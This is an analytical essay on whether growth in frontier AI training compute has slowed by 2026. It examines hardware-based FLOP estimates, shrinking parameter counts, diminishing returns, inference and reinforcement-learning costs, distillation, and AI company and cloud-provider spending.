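New disclosure rules have not solved the problem. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared for the European Union, lists the size of the model's text data only as "More than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three options on the form, and does not include a parameter count or training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, would fall into the same category, because its 405 billion parameters and about 3.8×10^25 FLOP of training compute imply nearly 16 trillion tokens.

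Anthropic has revealed just as little about its largest models. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

### What the hardware implies about 2026

OpenAI has at least confirmed that its training runs are growing again. It described GPT-6 Astra as its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 graphics chips (GPUs) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark as saying that pre-training used that many chips. Astra must therefore have used more compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI had predicted a year earlier.

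The chip count also allows a rough estimate of the FLOP. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the chips were about 100,000 of the company's Grace Blackwell generation, as reported in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). Each can perform at most about 2.5×10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, or twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Suppose that the run reached 40% of that peak, a reasonable figure for a large cluster:

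100,000 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.4 = 10^20 operations a second

Three months at this rate would give about 8×10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or 1.6×10^27 with 8-bit numbers. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run took. According to *GPT 6*, a web page that collects statements about the model, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said on 12 March 2026 that the company was training a model at the first Stargate site. If that was Astra, as the page suggests, training could have lasted nearly six months before the September release. Six months with 8-bit numbers would give about 3×10^27 FLOP.

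All these figures fall between Grok 4's 5×10^26 and the 5.3×10^27 that the 5×-per-year trend line gives for September 2026. To reach that line, even with 8-bit numbers, OpenAI would have needed to run 100,000 chips for ten months or about 170,000 for six. On these figures, training compute grew between 2.9× and 4.2× per year from GPT-4 to Astra.

An estimate for Anthropic's largest models is in the same range. An analyst on an online forum calculated in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 probably took about 1.3×10^27 FLOP to train, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may have taken as much. The analyst assumed that Anthropic used the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for three months of pre-training, with 8-bit numbers and at 40% of peak speed. The number of chips was inferred from the company's likely total capacity, so the estimate reflects what Anthropic could reasonably have used, and the real figure could be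 several times higher or lower. If the estimate is right, training compute grew about 3.6× per year from GPT-4 to Mythos 5.

These runs would also have come sooner than Epoch AI's Josh You expected. In autumn 2025, he predicted that no developer would carry out a 10^27 FLOP pre-training run until 2027. He explained in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of that size would have used around half of them for three months. The article also mentions a claim that xAI had already reached 10^27 FLOP, but calls it dubious.

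The size of the largest data centres provides another check. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the capacity of the largest site in December 2025 at a little over 4×10^26 FLOP of training a month with 16-bit numbers. At that rate, a run of 8×10^27 FLOP would have taken about 19 months. By November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). With a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it could do such a run in about five months at 40% of peak, if it did nothing else.

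SpaceXAI trained its Grok 4.5 model on computing capacity that it also leases to Anthropic and Google, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A run of 8×10^27 FLOP was physically possible by late 2026, especially with 8-bit numbers or across several sites, but it would have used a large part of the best hardware any company had.

If Astra took about 1.5×10^27 FLOP, near the middle of its range, it used about three times as much compute as Grok 4, but there is no official estimate of that increase. Secrecy would then account for a factor of about three in the sixteenfold gap between Grok 4 and the trend line. The remaining factor of about five would reflect a real slowdown, with training runs smaller than the trend predicted.

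A larger run could still be undisclosed. Epoch AI thinks the largest models usually become public, but often some time after training. SpaceX stated in its May 2026 stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2. In August, Musk still planned to release it before the end of the year, according to *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026). If SpaceXAI used a large share of the site for several months, Grok 5 could come much closer to the trend line than any model so far.

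### What to count when models train on other models' output

Even if companies disclosed more, not every comparison would be settled, because it is no longer obvious what to count as a model's training compute. OpenAI trained Astra partly on data generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and generating that data also took compute. Epoch AI asks whether, when a larger model generates training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

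The choice of which compute to count can change an estimate greatly. Epoch AI's recent table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5×10^20 FLOP, about 300 times less than the roughly 2×10^23 implied by Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3. The newer figure makes sense if it counts only the compute used to adjust the network and leaves out the simulated games. On that definition, AlphaGo Zero would not have set a record, and the two systems that complicated the search for a slowdown around 2017 would no longer stand out.

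The effect is probably much smaller for frontier language models, though nobody outside the companies can measure it. But pre-training is a shrinking share of the total, so comparing a 2026 pre-training figure with GPT-4's will make growth look slower than it was.

### Why parameter counts grew much more slowly

Parameter counts seem to show a much sharper slowdown. The research firm Omdia found that the number of parameters in frontier models grew more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021 but has grown only about 5% a year since, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* (2026). At that rate, a trillion parameters in 2021 would grow to less than 1.3 trillion by 2026.

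Training compute did not level off as parameter counts did, mainly because developers used far more data. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia released in October 2021, had 530 billion parameters and took 8.6×10^23 FLOP to train. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had only 405 billion parameters but took 44 times as much compute. Dividing each model's training compute by six times its parameter count gives about 270 billion training tokens for Megatron-Turing NLG and nearly 16 trillion for Llama 3.1. Parameters and compute had previously risen together. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, parameters increased 117-fold and compute about 160-fold.

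Many newer models also use only some of their parameters at a time. These "mixture of experts" models send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, and only the parameters active for that token count in the formula for training compute. The forum analyst's estimate for a 2026 model, for example, assumes 10 trillion parameters, of which about 1.3 trillion are active, and 160 trillion training tokens. Six times 1.3 trillion times 160 trillion is about 1.3×10^27 operations. Post-training further weakens the link between parameter count and compute, since it adds computation without adding parameters.

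Omdia's Alexander Harrowell attributes much of the slowdown in parameter growth to AI agents, which get some of their performance from software tools instead of a larger model. That may well be a reason to keep models small now, but it doesn't explain why growth slowed after 2021, years before agents were widely used. The shift to more training data after Chinchilla fits the timing better.

It is also unclear how well the 5% figure describes the largest models of 2026, since companies such as Anthropic no longer publish their models' sizes. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, as rumours suggest, and Mythos 5 has 10 trillion, the parameter counts of the largest models grew by about 70% a year between them. That is much faster than the growth Omdia found, but much slower than the growth in compute.

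Changes in model size can be irregular, as in the Grok series. R&D World reported rumours of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4 and 6 trillion for Grok 5. Grok 4.5, which comes between them, has only 1.5 trillion, and a successor with 2 trillion was finishing its initial training in July 2026, according to a post by Musk that Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026) describes.

Newer hardware makes larger models more practical. To answer quickly, a model has to fit in the memory of a small group of closely connected chips. The forum analyst estimates that this limited models to around 1.3 trillion parameters on servers from 2023 and 2024, and that the later Blackwell racks can handle 20 trillion or more. If so, part of the plateau that Omdia measured came from a memory limit that no longer applies.

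## Why do developers not simply train a much larger model?

In 2025 the leading developers had enough chips to train much larger models than the ones they released. Yet OpenAI used less compute to build GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. As a model gets larger, each extra dollar improves it less, and the model costs more to run every time someone uses it. Developers had also found that they could improve a small model very cheaply through post-training, and that they could use a large model to train smaller ones.

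### Each improvement costs more than the last

Researchers can predict fairly well how much a model will improve with more compute. They measure its errors by its loss, a number that shows how far its predictions are from the right answers. Loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute, and it follows what mathematicians call a power law, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains. For training compute C, the simplest form is

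loss = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers estimate from small models. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, so a power law appears as a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. If b is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 11%. Going from $1 million to $10 million buys that improvement for $9 million. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion buys the same proportional improvement for $9 billion.

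Loss means little to most people, so Lohn converted one of OpenAI's scaling curves into success rates and dollars. OpenAI had tested models of different sizes on 23 fairly easy problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Each model attempted each problem many times, and OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the success rates. OpenAI reported compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so Lohn calculated dollar amounts by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million.

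| Training budget | Success rate | Cost of each extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% | |
| $100 million | 74% | $9 million |
| $1 billion | About 80% | $150 million |
| $1 trillion | 91% | $90 billion |

The last two rows extend the curve well beyond any model OpenAI had trained, so they are more useful for illustrating diminishing returns than for predicting exact scores. By November 2023, a system that adapted GPT-4 for programming had beaten the score projected for a trillion-dollar model without the need to train a larger model. It solved 94.4% of HumanEval, while GPT-4 alone solved 67% of the full test. Lohn calculated that reaching 94.4% through scaling alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. A power law fitted to Lohn's rounded figures for $100 million and $1 trillion gives about $50 trillion, which is still unaffordable.

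HumanEval has since become much less useful for measuring the best models, because they now solve nearly all of it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that many other benchmarks have become obsolete in the same way. Any test with a maximum score also exaggerates diminishing returns, because a model at 91% can gain only nine more points, however much better it becomes at harder work.

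Small technical gains can also have large practical effects. Lohn gives the example of multiplication, where a model writes the answer one digit at a time and gets no credit unless every digit is right. For a ten-digit answer, raising the accuracy on each digit from 80% to 95% raises the share of correct answers from 11% to 60%. The same is true of tasks with many steps. Lohn therefore thought larger investments might still be justified despite sharply diminishing returns.

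OpenAI's figures now give some support to that possibility. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed it as a common measure of progress. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so lower values are better.

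GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's figures. GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a 40% chance, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 gave it 47%. Despite this seemingly minor improvement, the later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, far beyond GPT-4's reach. Some of that ability came from reinforcement learning, which the loss does not measure. Raschka would like to see these losses plotted against training FLOP. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much compute each improvement in loss took.

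A much smaller developer did publish such a chart. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives the loss of four models trained with about 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Their losses on private computer code were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte. The first two tenfold increases in compute each cut the loss by 9–10%, while the third cut it by only 4%. That smaller drop could easily be an accident of the largest run.

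Magic's results also show that developers can improve their training methods instead of spending more. The company matched the loss of a leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million on a model that it estimates would have cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's methods. A developer that can find savings like these has a good reason to pay for research before it pays for a larger run. But it can then use the better methods in a larger run too, as Magic plans to do.

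### Larger models cost more to run

A developer pays for training once, but pays for inference with every request. Inference costs rise with the training budget, at a rate that depends on how the developer splits that budget between a larger model and more data.

Google's Chinchilla research gave a rule for that choice. To get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, a developer should increase parameters and training tokens in the same proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. With N parameters and 20N tokens, the usual approximation for training compute becomes

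training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

The best number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. The cost of producing a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, because the chips must read and use all of them. Inference cost per token therefore also grows with the square root of training compute, so a model trained with 100 times as much compute costs about ten times as much per token to run.

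Lohn put dollar amounts on this relationship:

inference cost per 1,000 tokens ≈ 2.35×10^−5 × √(training cost)

For a $100 million model, the square root is 10,000 and the formula gives about $0.24 per thousand tokens. The formula is based on an estimate of how long a chip takes to read the model from memory. Lohn's fit to the Chinchilla results implies that $100 million is enough to train a model with about 590 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.2 trillion bytes. Nvidia's A100 chip can read about 2 trillion bytes a second, so one pass through the model, which produces one token, takes 0.59 seconds of chip time. Lohn priced an A100 at about $1.45 an hour, or 0.04 cents a second, so a token costs about 0.024 cents and a thousand tokens cost about 24 cents.

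The appendix to Lohn's brief misprints the A100's memory bandwidth as 2 GB/s (2 billion bytes a second). The result requires 2 TB/s, which is a thousand times faster. With the printed figure, a thousand tokens would cost about $240.

A more important problem is that the calculation assigns the cost of a whole pass through memory to one user. Providers batch many requests together, so each pass produces a token for every request. Lohn mentions batch size as a factor but leaves it out of the formula. Larger batches can keep lowering the cost per token until the arithmetic takes as long as reading from memory. A 590-billion-parameter model needs about 1.2 trillion operations per token. At the 163 trillion operations a second that Lohn assumes for training on an A100, those operations cost about $0.003 per thousand tokens, or one-eightieth of the formula's result.

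OpenAI charged $0.12 per thousand tokens at the time, so Lohn suggested that it might be recovering only half its costs. Batching makes that much less likely. Lohn also calculated that a smaller model with fewer bits per parameter would reduce the cost to about $0.04, even without batching. But the square-root relationship still holds after these corrections, because the arithmetic for each token also grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If training compute grew 5× per year and developers followed the Chinchilla rule, computation per token would grow about 2.2× per year. With chip performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, the cost of a token would still rise by about half each year.

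Developers can avoid much of this increase by training smaller models for longer. The Chinchilla rule minimises the training compute needed to reach a given loss, but it doesn't account for compute used after release. A model with N parameters uses about 6N operations per token in training and 2N per token at inference, so its inference compute matches its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a trillion-parameter model trained on 21 trillion tokens, that point comes at 63 trillion. A developer that expects to go well past this point can save money by training a model with fewer parameters on more data, because the savings on inference outweigh the one-time cost of the extra training.

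Llama 3.1, for example, had about 39 training tokens per parameter, nearly twice the rule's ratio. tmychow estimates that GPT-4o and Claude 3.6 Sonnet, both released in 2024, were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4. They performed as well or better, partly because of better data and post-training. Developers have this incentive even if customers care only about quality and price, not model size.

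Serving costs explain the plateau in parameter counts better than they explain any slowdown in training compute. A developer can keep its model small and still use more compute by training on more tokens, as long as it can find or generate enough useful data.

A larger reasoning model could even cost less per answer, because a more capable model may need fewer tokens to reach one. If a model costs three times as much per token but uses a quarter as many tokens, each answer costs 25% less. tmychow expected this to eventually bring developers back to larger pre-training runs.

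### Why post-training was the better purchase in 2025

Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. Then developers began using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. It was also far cheaper, because post-training had used so little compute to begin with.

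Epoch AI illustrates the choice with round numbers. Suppose that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model with only $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could perform equally well overall, which would cut the training bill from $202 million to $22 million. Tripling the post-training budget would then add $4 million, while tripling the original pre-training budget would add $400 million.

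The actual costs were probably higher. Epoch AI thought that GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than Grok 4, which it put at about $500 million. The tenfold saving in pre-training is also a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark. But the advantage was so large that even a considerable error would not change which investment looked better.

OpenAI could have tried to get both benefits by applying the new post-training to GPT-4.5, but it probably didn't, according to Epoch AI, because reinforcement learning requires many experiments, and each one takes longer and uses more compute on a larger model. Reinforcement learning also needs carefully designed tasks and data, and OpenAI did not yet have enough of them. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model let OpenAI improve its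 methods quickly and release a better product by August 2025. Lower inference costs may also have mattered, but Epoch AI was unsure how much, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it.

GPT-4.5's poor reception made it harder to argue for more pre-training. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw that as a disaster. GPT-4.5 also scored below OpenAI's o3-mini, which was 50 times cheaper. Within about six weeks of GPT-4.5's release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model.

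Despite that disappointment, additional pre-training compute was still improving models. tmychow estimated how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, using eight Llama 3 models that ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta had released them all within eight months, so differences in training methods should have had little effect on the comparison. tmychow then projected the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as projected, but by then reasoning models offered better performance for less money.

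Epoch AI expected that developers could only briefly keep scaling up reinforcement learning without adding much to their total training compute. By one estimate, they were increasing reinforcement-learning compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach 10% after four months and equal pre-training after eight. From then on, tripling it would roughly double the whole training budget, and developers would again have reason to consider a larger base model. Epoch AI based its correct prediction about the size of GPT-6 on this reasoning, though it had warned that shortages of data or training tasks could interfere.

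### How well does reinforcement learning scale?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning could not keep delivering large gains from modest amounts of compute. If it could, developers could put off larger pre-training runs for years. His evidence came mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows how scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, change with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows how they change with the compute used for inference.

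A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it roughly half as much, from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. Charts for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, fit this estimate, since a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

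Ord compared these gains with those from the hundredfold increases in pre-training between GPT generations up to GPT-4. Earlier research suggests that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about a thousandfold increase in inference. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching the gain from one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

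| Improvement | More pre-training | More inference | More reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 80% on AIME | | 100× | 10,000× |
| Equivalent of one GPT generation | 100× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

Part of the reason is that a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. Pre-training corrects the model on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens and then be trained only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

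Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, the total rises by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025, and Ord thought that the other leading developers were close to it. A further millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would take five years of the world's electricity production, even if every existing data centre were replaced by five filled with new chips.

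Ord concluded that reinforcement learning might have room for another tenfold increase, but that later gains would have to come mainly from letting models think for longer. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it has to pay for longer thinking every time a model answers. Much of the gain from the first reasoning models already came from longer thinking. In one example Ord discusses, the reasoning model made productive use of about 30 times as many tokens.

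Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the 10,000-fold figure was based on little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, so Ord had to infer the scale from its markings and the slopes from a few points. The slope also depends on the algorithm. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and found that the best method improved more than twice as fast with compute as a common older one. OpenAI had little reason to look for such savings in o1 and o3, because reinforcement learning was still a small part of the cost.

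Ord's numbers depend heavily on this slope, because it determines how many orders of magnitude more compute each gain requires. If better methods doubled the slope, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold, and the millionfold increase to 1,000-fold. A thousandfold increase would still be extremely expensive, but developers could reach part of it within a few years. However, Khatri and colleagues ran their experiments at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. They also found that S-shaped curves fit the gains well, so performance on a given set of tasks eventually levels off, and developers then need new tasks as well as more compute.

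Epoch AI also disputed that long reasoning would remain so expensive, estimating that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by very roughly 5–10× per year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, which made the result about three times cheaper even though each token cost more. This is a stronger argument against a lasting cost burden than against Ord's view of the frontier, because each new level of capability is still expensive when it first becomes possible.

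Results since then show that models can still improve a lot without a better base model. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but o3's capability score was 149 against GPT-4o's 127, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence range 35% to 75%). Part of that rise may come from longer reasoning, so the result doesn't refute Ord, but it suggests that post-training kept improving models after its first year, when it was cheap, at least for open models.

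In late 2026, the forum writer nostalgebraist looked at the same index for individual companies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both increases, with Anthropic benefiting later. Neither company has clearly fallen back to its old rate. If Ord's limit had already stopped progress, a slowdown should have followed, though larger pre-training runs in 2026 could have hidden it.

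Even if Ord is largely right, training compute could keep growing. When extra reinforcement learning becomes expensive, pre-training looks more attractive. Pre-training a stronger base model also makes reinforcement learning work better, according to tmychow, and improves performance across all subjects at once. Reinforcement learning tends to improve a model in the subjects it covers and can make it worse at others, so a developer with many kinds of customers would have to pay for it separately in each field.

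### Large models as teachers

Distillation gives developers a reason to train a large model even if few customers use it. The large model generates answers or worked solutions, and the developer trains a smaller model on them. The smaller model then handles most requests at a much lower cost.

In the most favourable case, distillation would let a small model fully match a large one. Under Lohn's formula, a $1 billion model costs about $0.74 per thousand tokens to run and a $10 million model about $0.07. The saving from running the small model would pay back the $1 billion after about 1.5 trillion tokens, or up to about 120 trillion with the much lower running costs that batching allows. Only a company with very heavy use could justify the larger model on that basis, but several distilled models could share the cost of one large model.

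In practice, distillation loses some of the larger model's abilities. In 2023 Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a few hundred dollars' worth of ChatGPT's output and reported that human judges rated it about as highly as ChatGPT. Other researchers then found that Alpaca had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge, though later methods closed part of the gap. Lohn expected narrow skills to transfer more easily than broad knowledge, because a small model has less room to store facts. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

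Reasoning models made distillation more useful because developers can now train a smaller model on a large model's complete worked solutions. Developers also use output from older models to train larger ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. A developer can therefore recover part of a large model's cost through later models, even if it sells little direct access to the large model itself.

Competitors can use the same method. Alpaca's low cost showed that an outsider could copy part of a model's ability for a tiny fraction of what the original developer had spent. Lohn warned that copies could undercut the original and leave its developer unable to recover the cost of training. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping its largest model private and selling access only to the smaller ones. Competitors could then copy only what the smaller models had learned, but the developer would lose revenue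 from customers willing to pay for the best model.

Distillation therefore makes a large model more valuable to its developer but reduces the share of that value the developer can keep. Which effect is stronger depends on how soon copies appear and how much worse they are than the original. Copying does little to discourage the next large run if a copy takes a year to appear and the original has already earned back its cost by then. If a copy takes only a month, the developer may do better to wait for another company to pay for training a large model, then distill that model.

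### Which mechanisms produce a lasting slowdown?

The shift to post-training best explains the missing growth of 2025, and that shift looks temporary. The latest evidence is *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The paper fits a kinked line to OpenAI's published figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At those rates, OpenAI's pre-training improved more in the nine months to November 2026 than in the previous three years.

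gw (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In Epoch AI's account, OpenAI instead chose post-training as the cheaper route. Both could be partly true, since technical trouble with large runs would have made post-training even more attractive. Either explanation would lead to a pause followed by rapid catching up, which matches the loss figures.

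However, the figures come from one company's own code and don't include training compute. Better algorithms or a larger share of code in the training data could have produced some of the improvement. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that his company's pre-training loss has also fallen over time, so OpenAI is not the only developer still improving its base models. The loss curves show that pre-training was still producing better models, but they don't establish that its compute is growing 5× per year again.

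Larger models will cost more to serve for as long as they take more computation per token, but this mostly affects how developers use their training compute. It gives them a reason to train smaller models on more data, to build models that use only some of their parameters at a time, and to distil large models into smaller ones. None of these requires a smaller training run. Copying could also reduce the incentive to train large models for as long as competitors have access to the models' output, but no one has measured how much it has affected any company's training budget.

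Diminishing returns are the most permanent of these pressures, but they can't explain a slowdown by themselves. Under a power law, a tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by the same proportion whether it costs $9 million or $9 billion, and developers accepted those returns throughout the years of fastest growth. But each tenfold increase costs more than the last, and a permanent slowdown begins only when the next increase costs more than a company can raise or expects to earn back.

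## Have companies become less willing to spend?

AI companies have raised their spending enormously since Lohn wrote, and the two leading developers and the largest cloud companies were all still raising it in late 2026. By then some companies were having trouble borrowing money or getting data centres finished, and many analysts expected spending to grow much more slowly from 2027. These problems and forecasts don't by themselves show that companies have become less willing to spend. A company that wants to spend but can't get a loan or a permit will probably spend once it can, and the forecasts are only opinions about what companies will do later.

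### What Lohn could see in 2023

Lohn had little direct evidence about company budgets beyond OpenAI's statement that it was not yet training GPT-5. A developer may delay its next large training run for reasons other than cost, such as unfinished research or a shortage of chips.

Later training runs suggest that developers were still willing to pay. By rough estimates, GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and Grok 4 cost $500 million, with the cost of the most expensive known run about doubling each year between them.

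Lohn's claim was about training budgets, so the cost of training runs is the most direct evidence for or against it, but developers have published almost nothing about what newer runs cost. Their total spending is much better documented, and it shows how much companies will pay for computing in general.

### What AI developers spend

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That quarterly rate is equivalent to almost $40 billion a year. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending has grown 4× per year and OpenAI's 3× per year.

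The accounts that Anthropic published before its planned stock-market listing support this estimate. Sacra, which researches private technology companies, reports computing and infrastructure costs of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. These costs grew 4.3×, about the average rate since 2023, so the figures show no slowdown in Anthropic's spending growth.

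Sacra's figures also make it possible to work out approximate costs for each quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | About $4.8 billion | About $3.4 billion | About $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | About $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic's computing costs rose by about 77% between the second and third quarters, while its revenue rose by 47%. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing it had bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. About $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations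 also contributed.

In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) puts the short-term purchases at $5 billion, about half of the quarter's computing bill. Part of the 77% increase in spending therefore came from higher prices, and the amount of computing grew by less than 77%. If short-term capacity cost twice as much as the same capacity under a long contract, the quarter's bill at long-contract prices would have been about $7.4 billion, still a third more than the second quarter's total bill.

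Anthropic's leaders argued for restraint. Dario Amodei, its chief executive and a co-author of OpenAI's 2018 post on compute, complained in December 2025 that "there are some players who are YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. In February 2026 he said that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less" than some of its competitors. Kim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that this caution was a mistake because Anthropic had underestimated how fast demand would grow.

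Investors initially disagreed with Kim. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened after its heavy spending, while Anthropic had shown discipline. Anthropic's third-quarter results fit Kim's view better, because after holding back earlier, the company was buying capacity at high short-term prices to meet its needs.

Nolan reports that Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion, most of it for computing and infrastructure. Spending that much on computing at the third quarter's rate would take almost 23 years, so Anthropic must expect much larger annual bills unless the contracts are extremely long. Much of the money is for dedicated data centres that should replace the expensive short-term capacity.

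Anthropic can pay for much of this. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, enough for about a year and a half of computing at the third quarter's rate.

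OpenAI has been willing to lose much more money. In 2025 it had an operating loss of nearly $21 billion, with revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron and described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Epoch AI still expects OpenAI to spend about three times as much on computing in 2026.

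### What the cloud companies spend

The largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) build most of the data centres that AI developers use. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was a record, 84% more than a year earlier. It also equalled 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. They expect to spend almost three times as much in 2026.

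| Company | Expected 2026 capex, as of January | Expected 2026 capex, as of October | Capex in the third quarter | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | +118% |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | +114% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | +80% |
| Microsoft | More than $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | +30% |
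| Total | More than $640 billion | $720–740 billion | $210 billion | +84% |

In October, all four companies expected to spend more than they or outside analysts had expected in January. For 2027, Amazon plans to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its capex to "increase significantly", but neither has given a figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a total of $1 trillion that year, about 37% more than the middle of their range for 2026.

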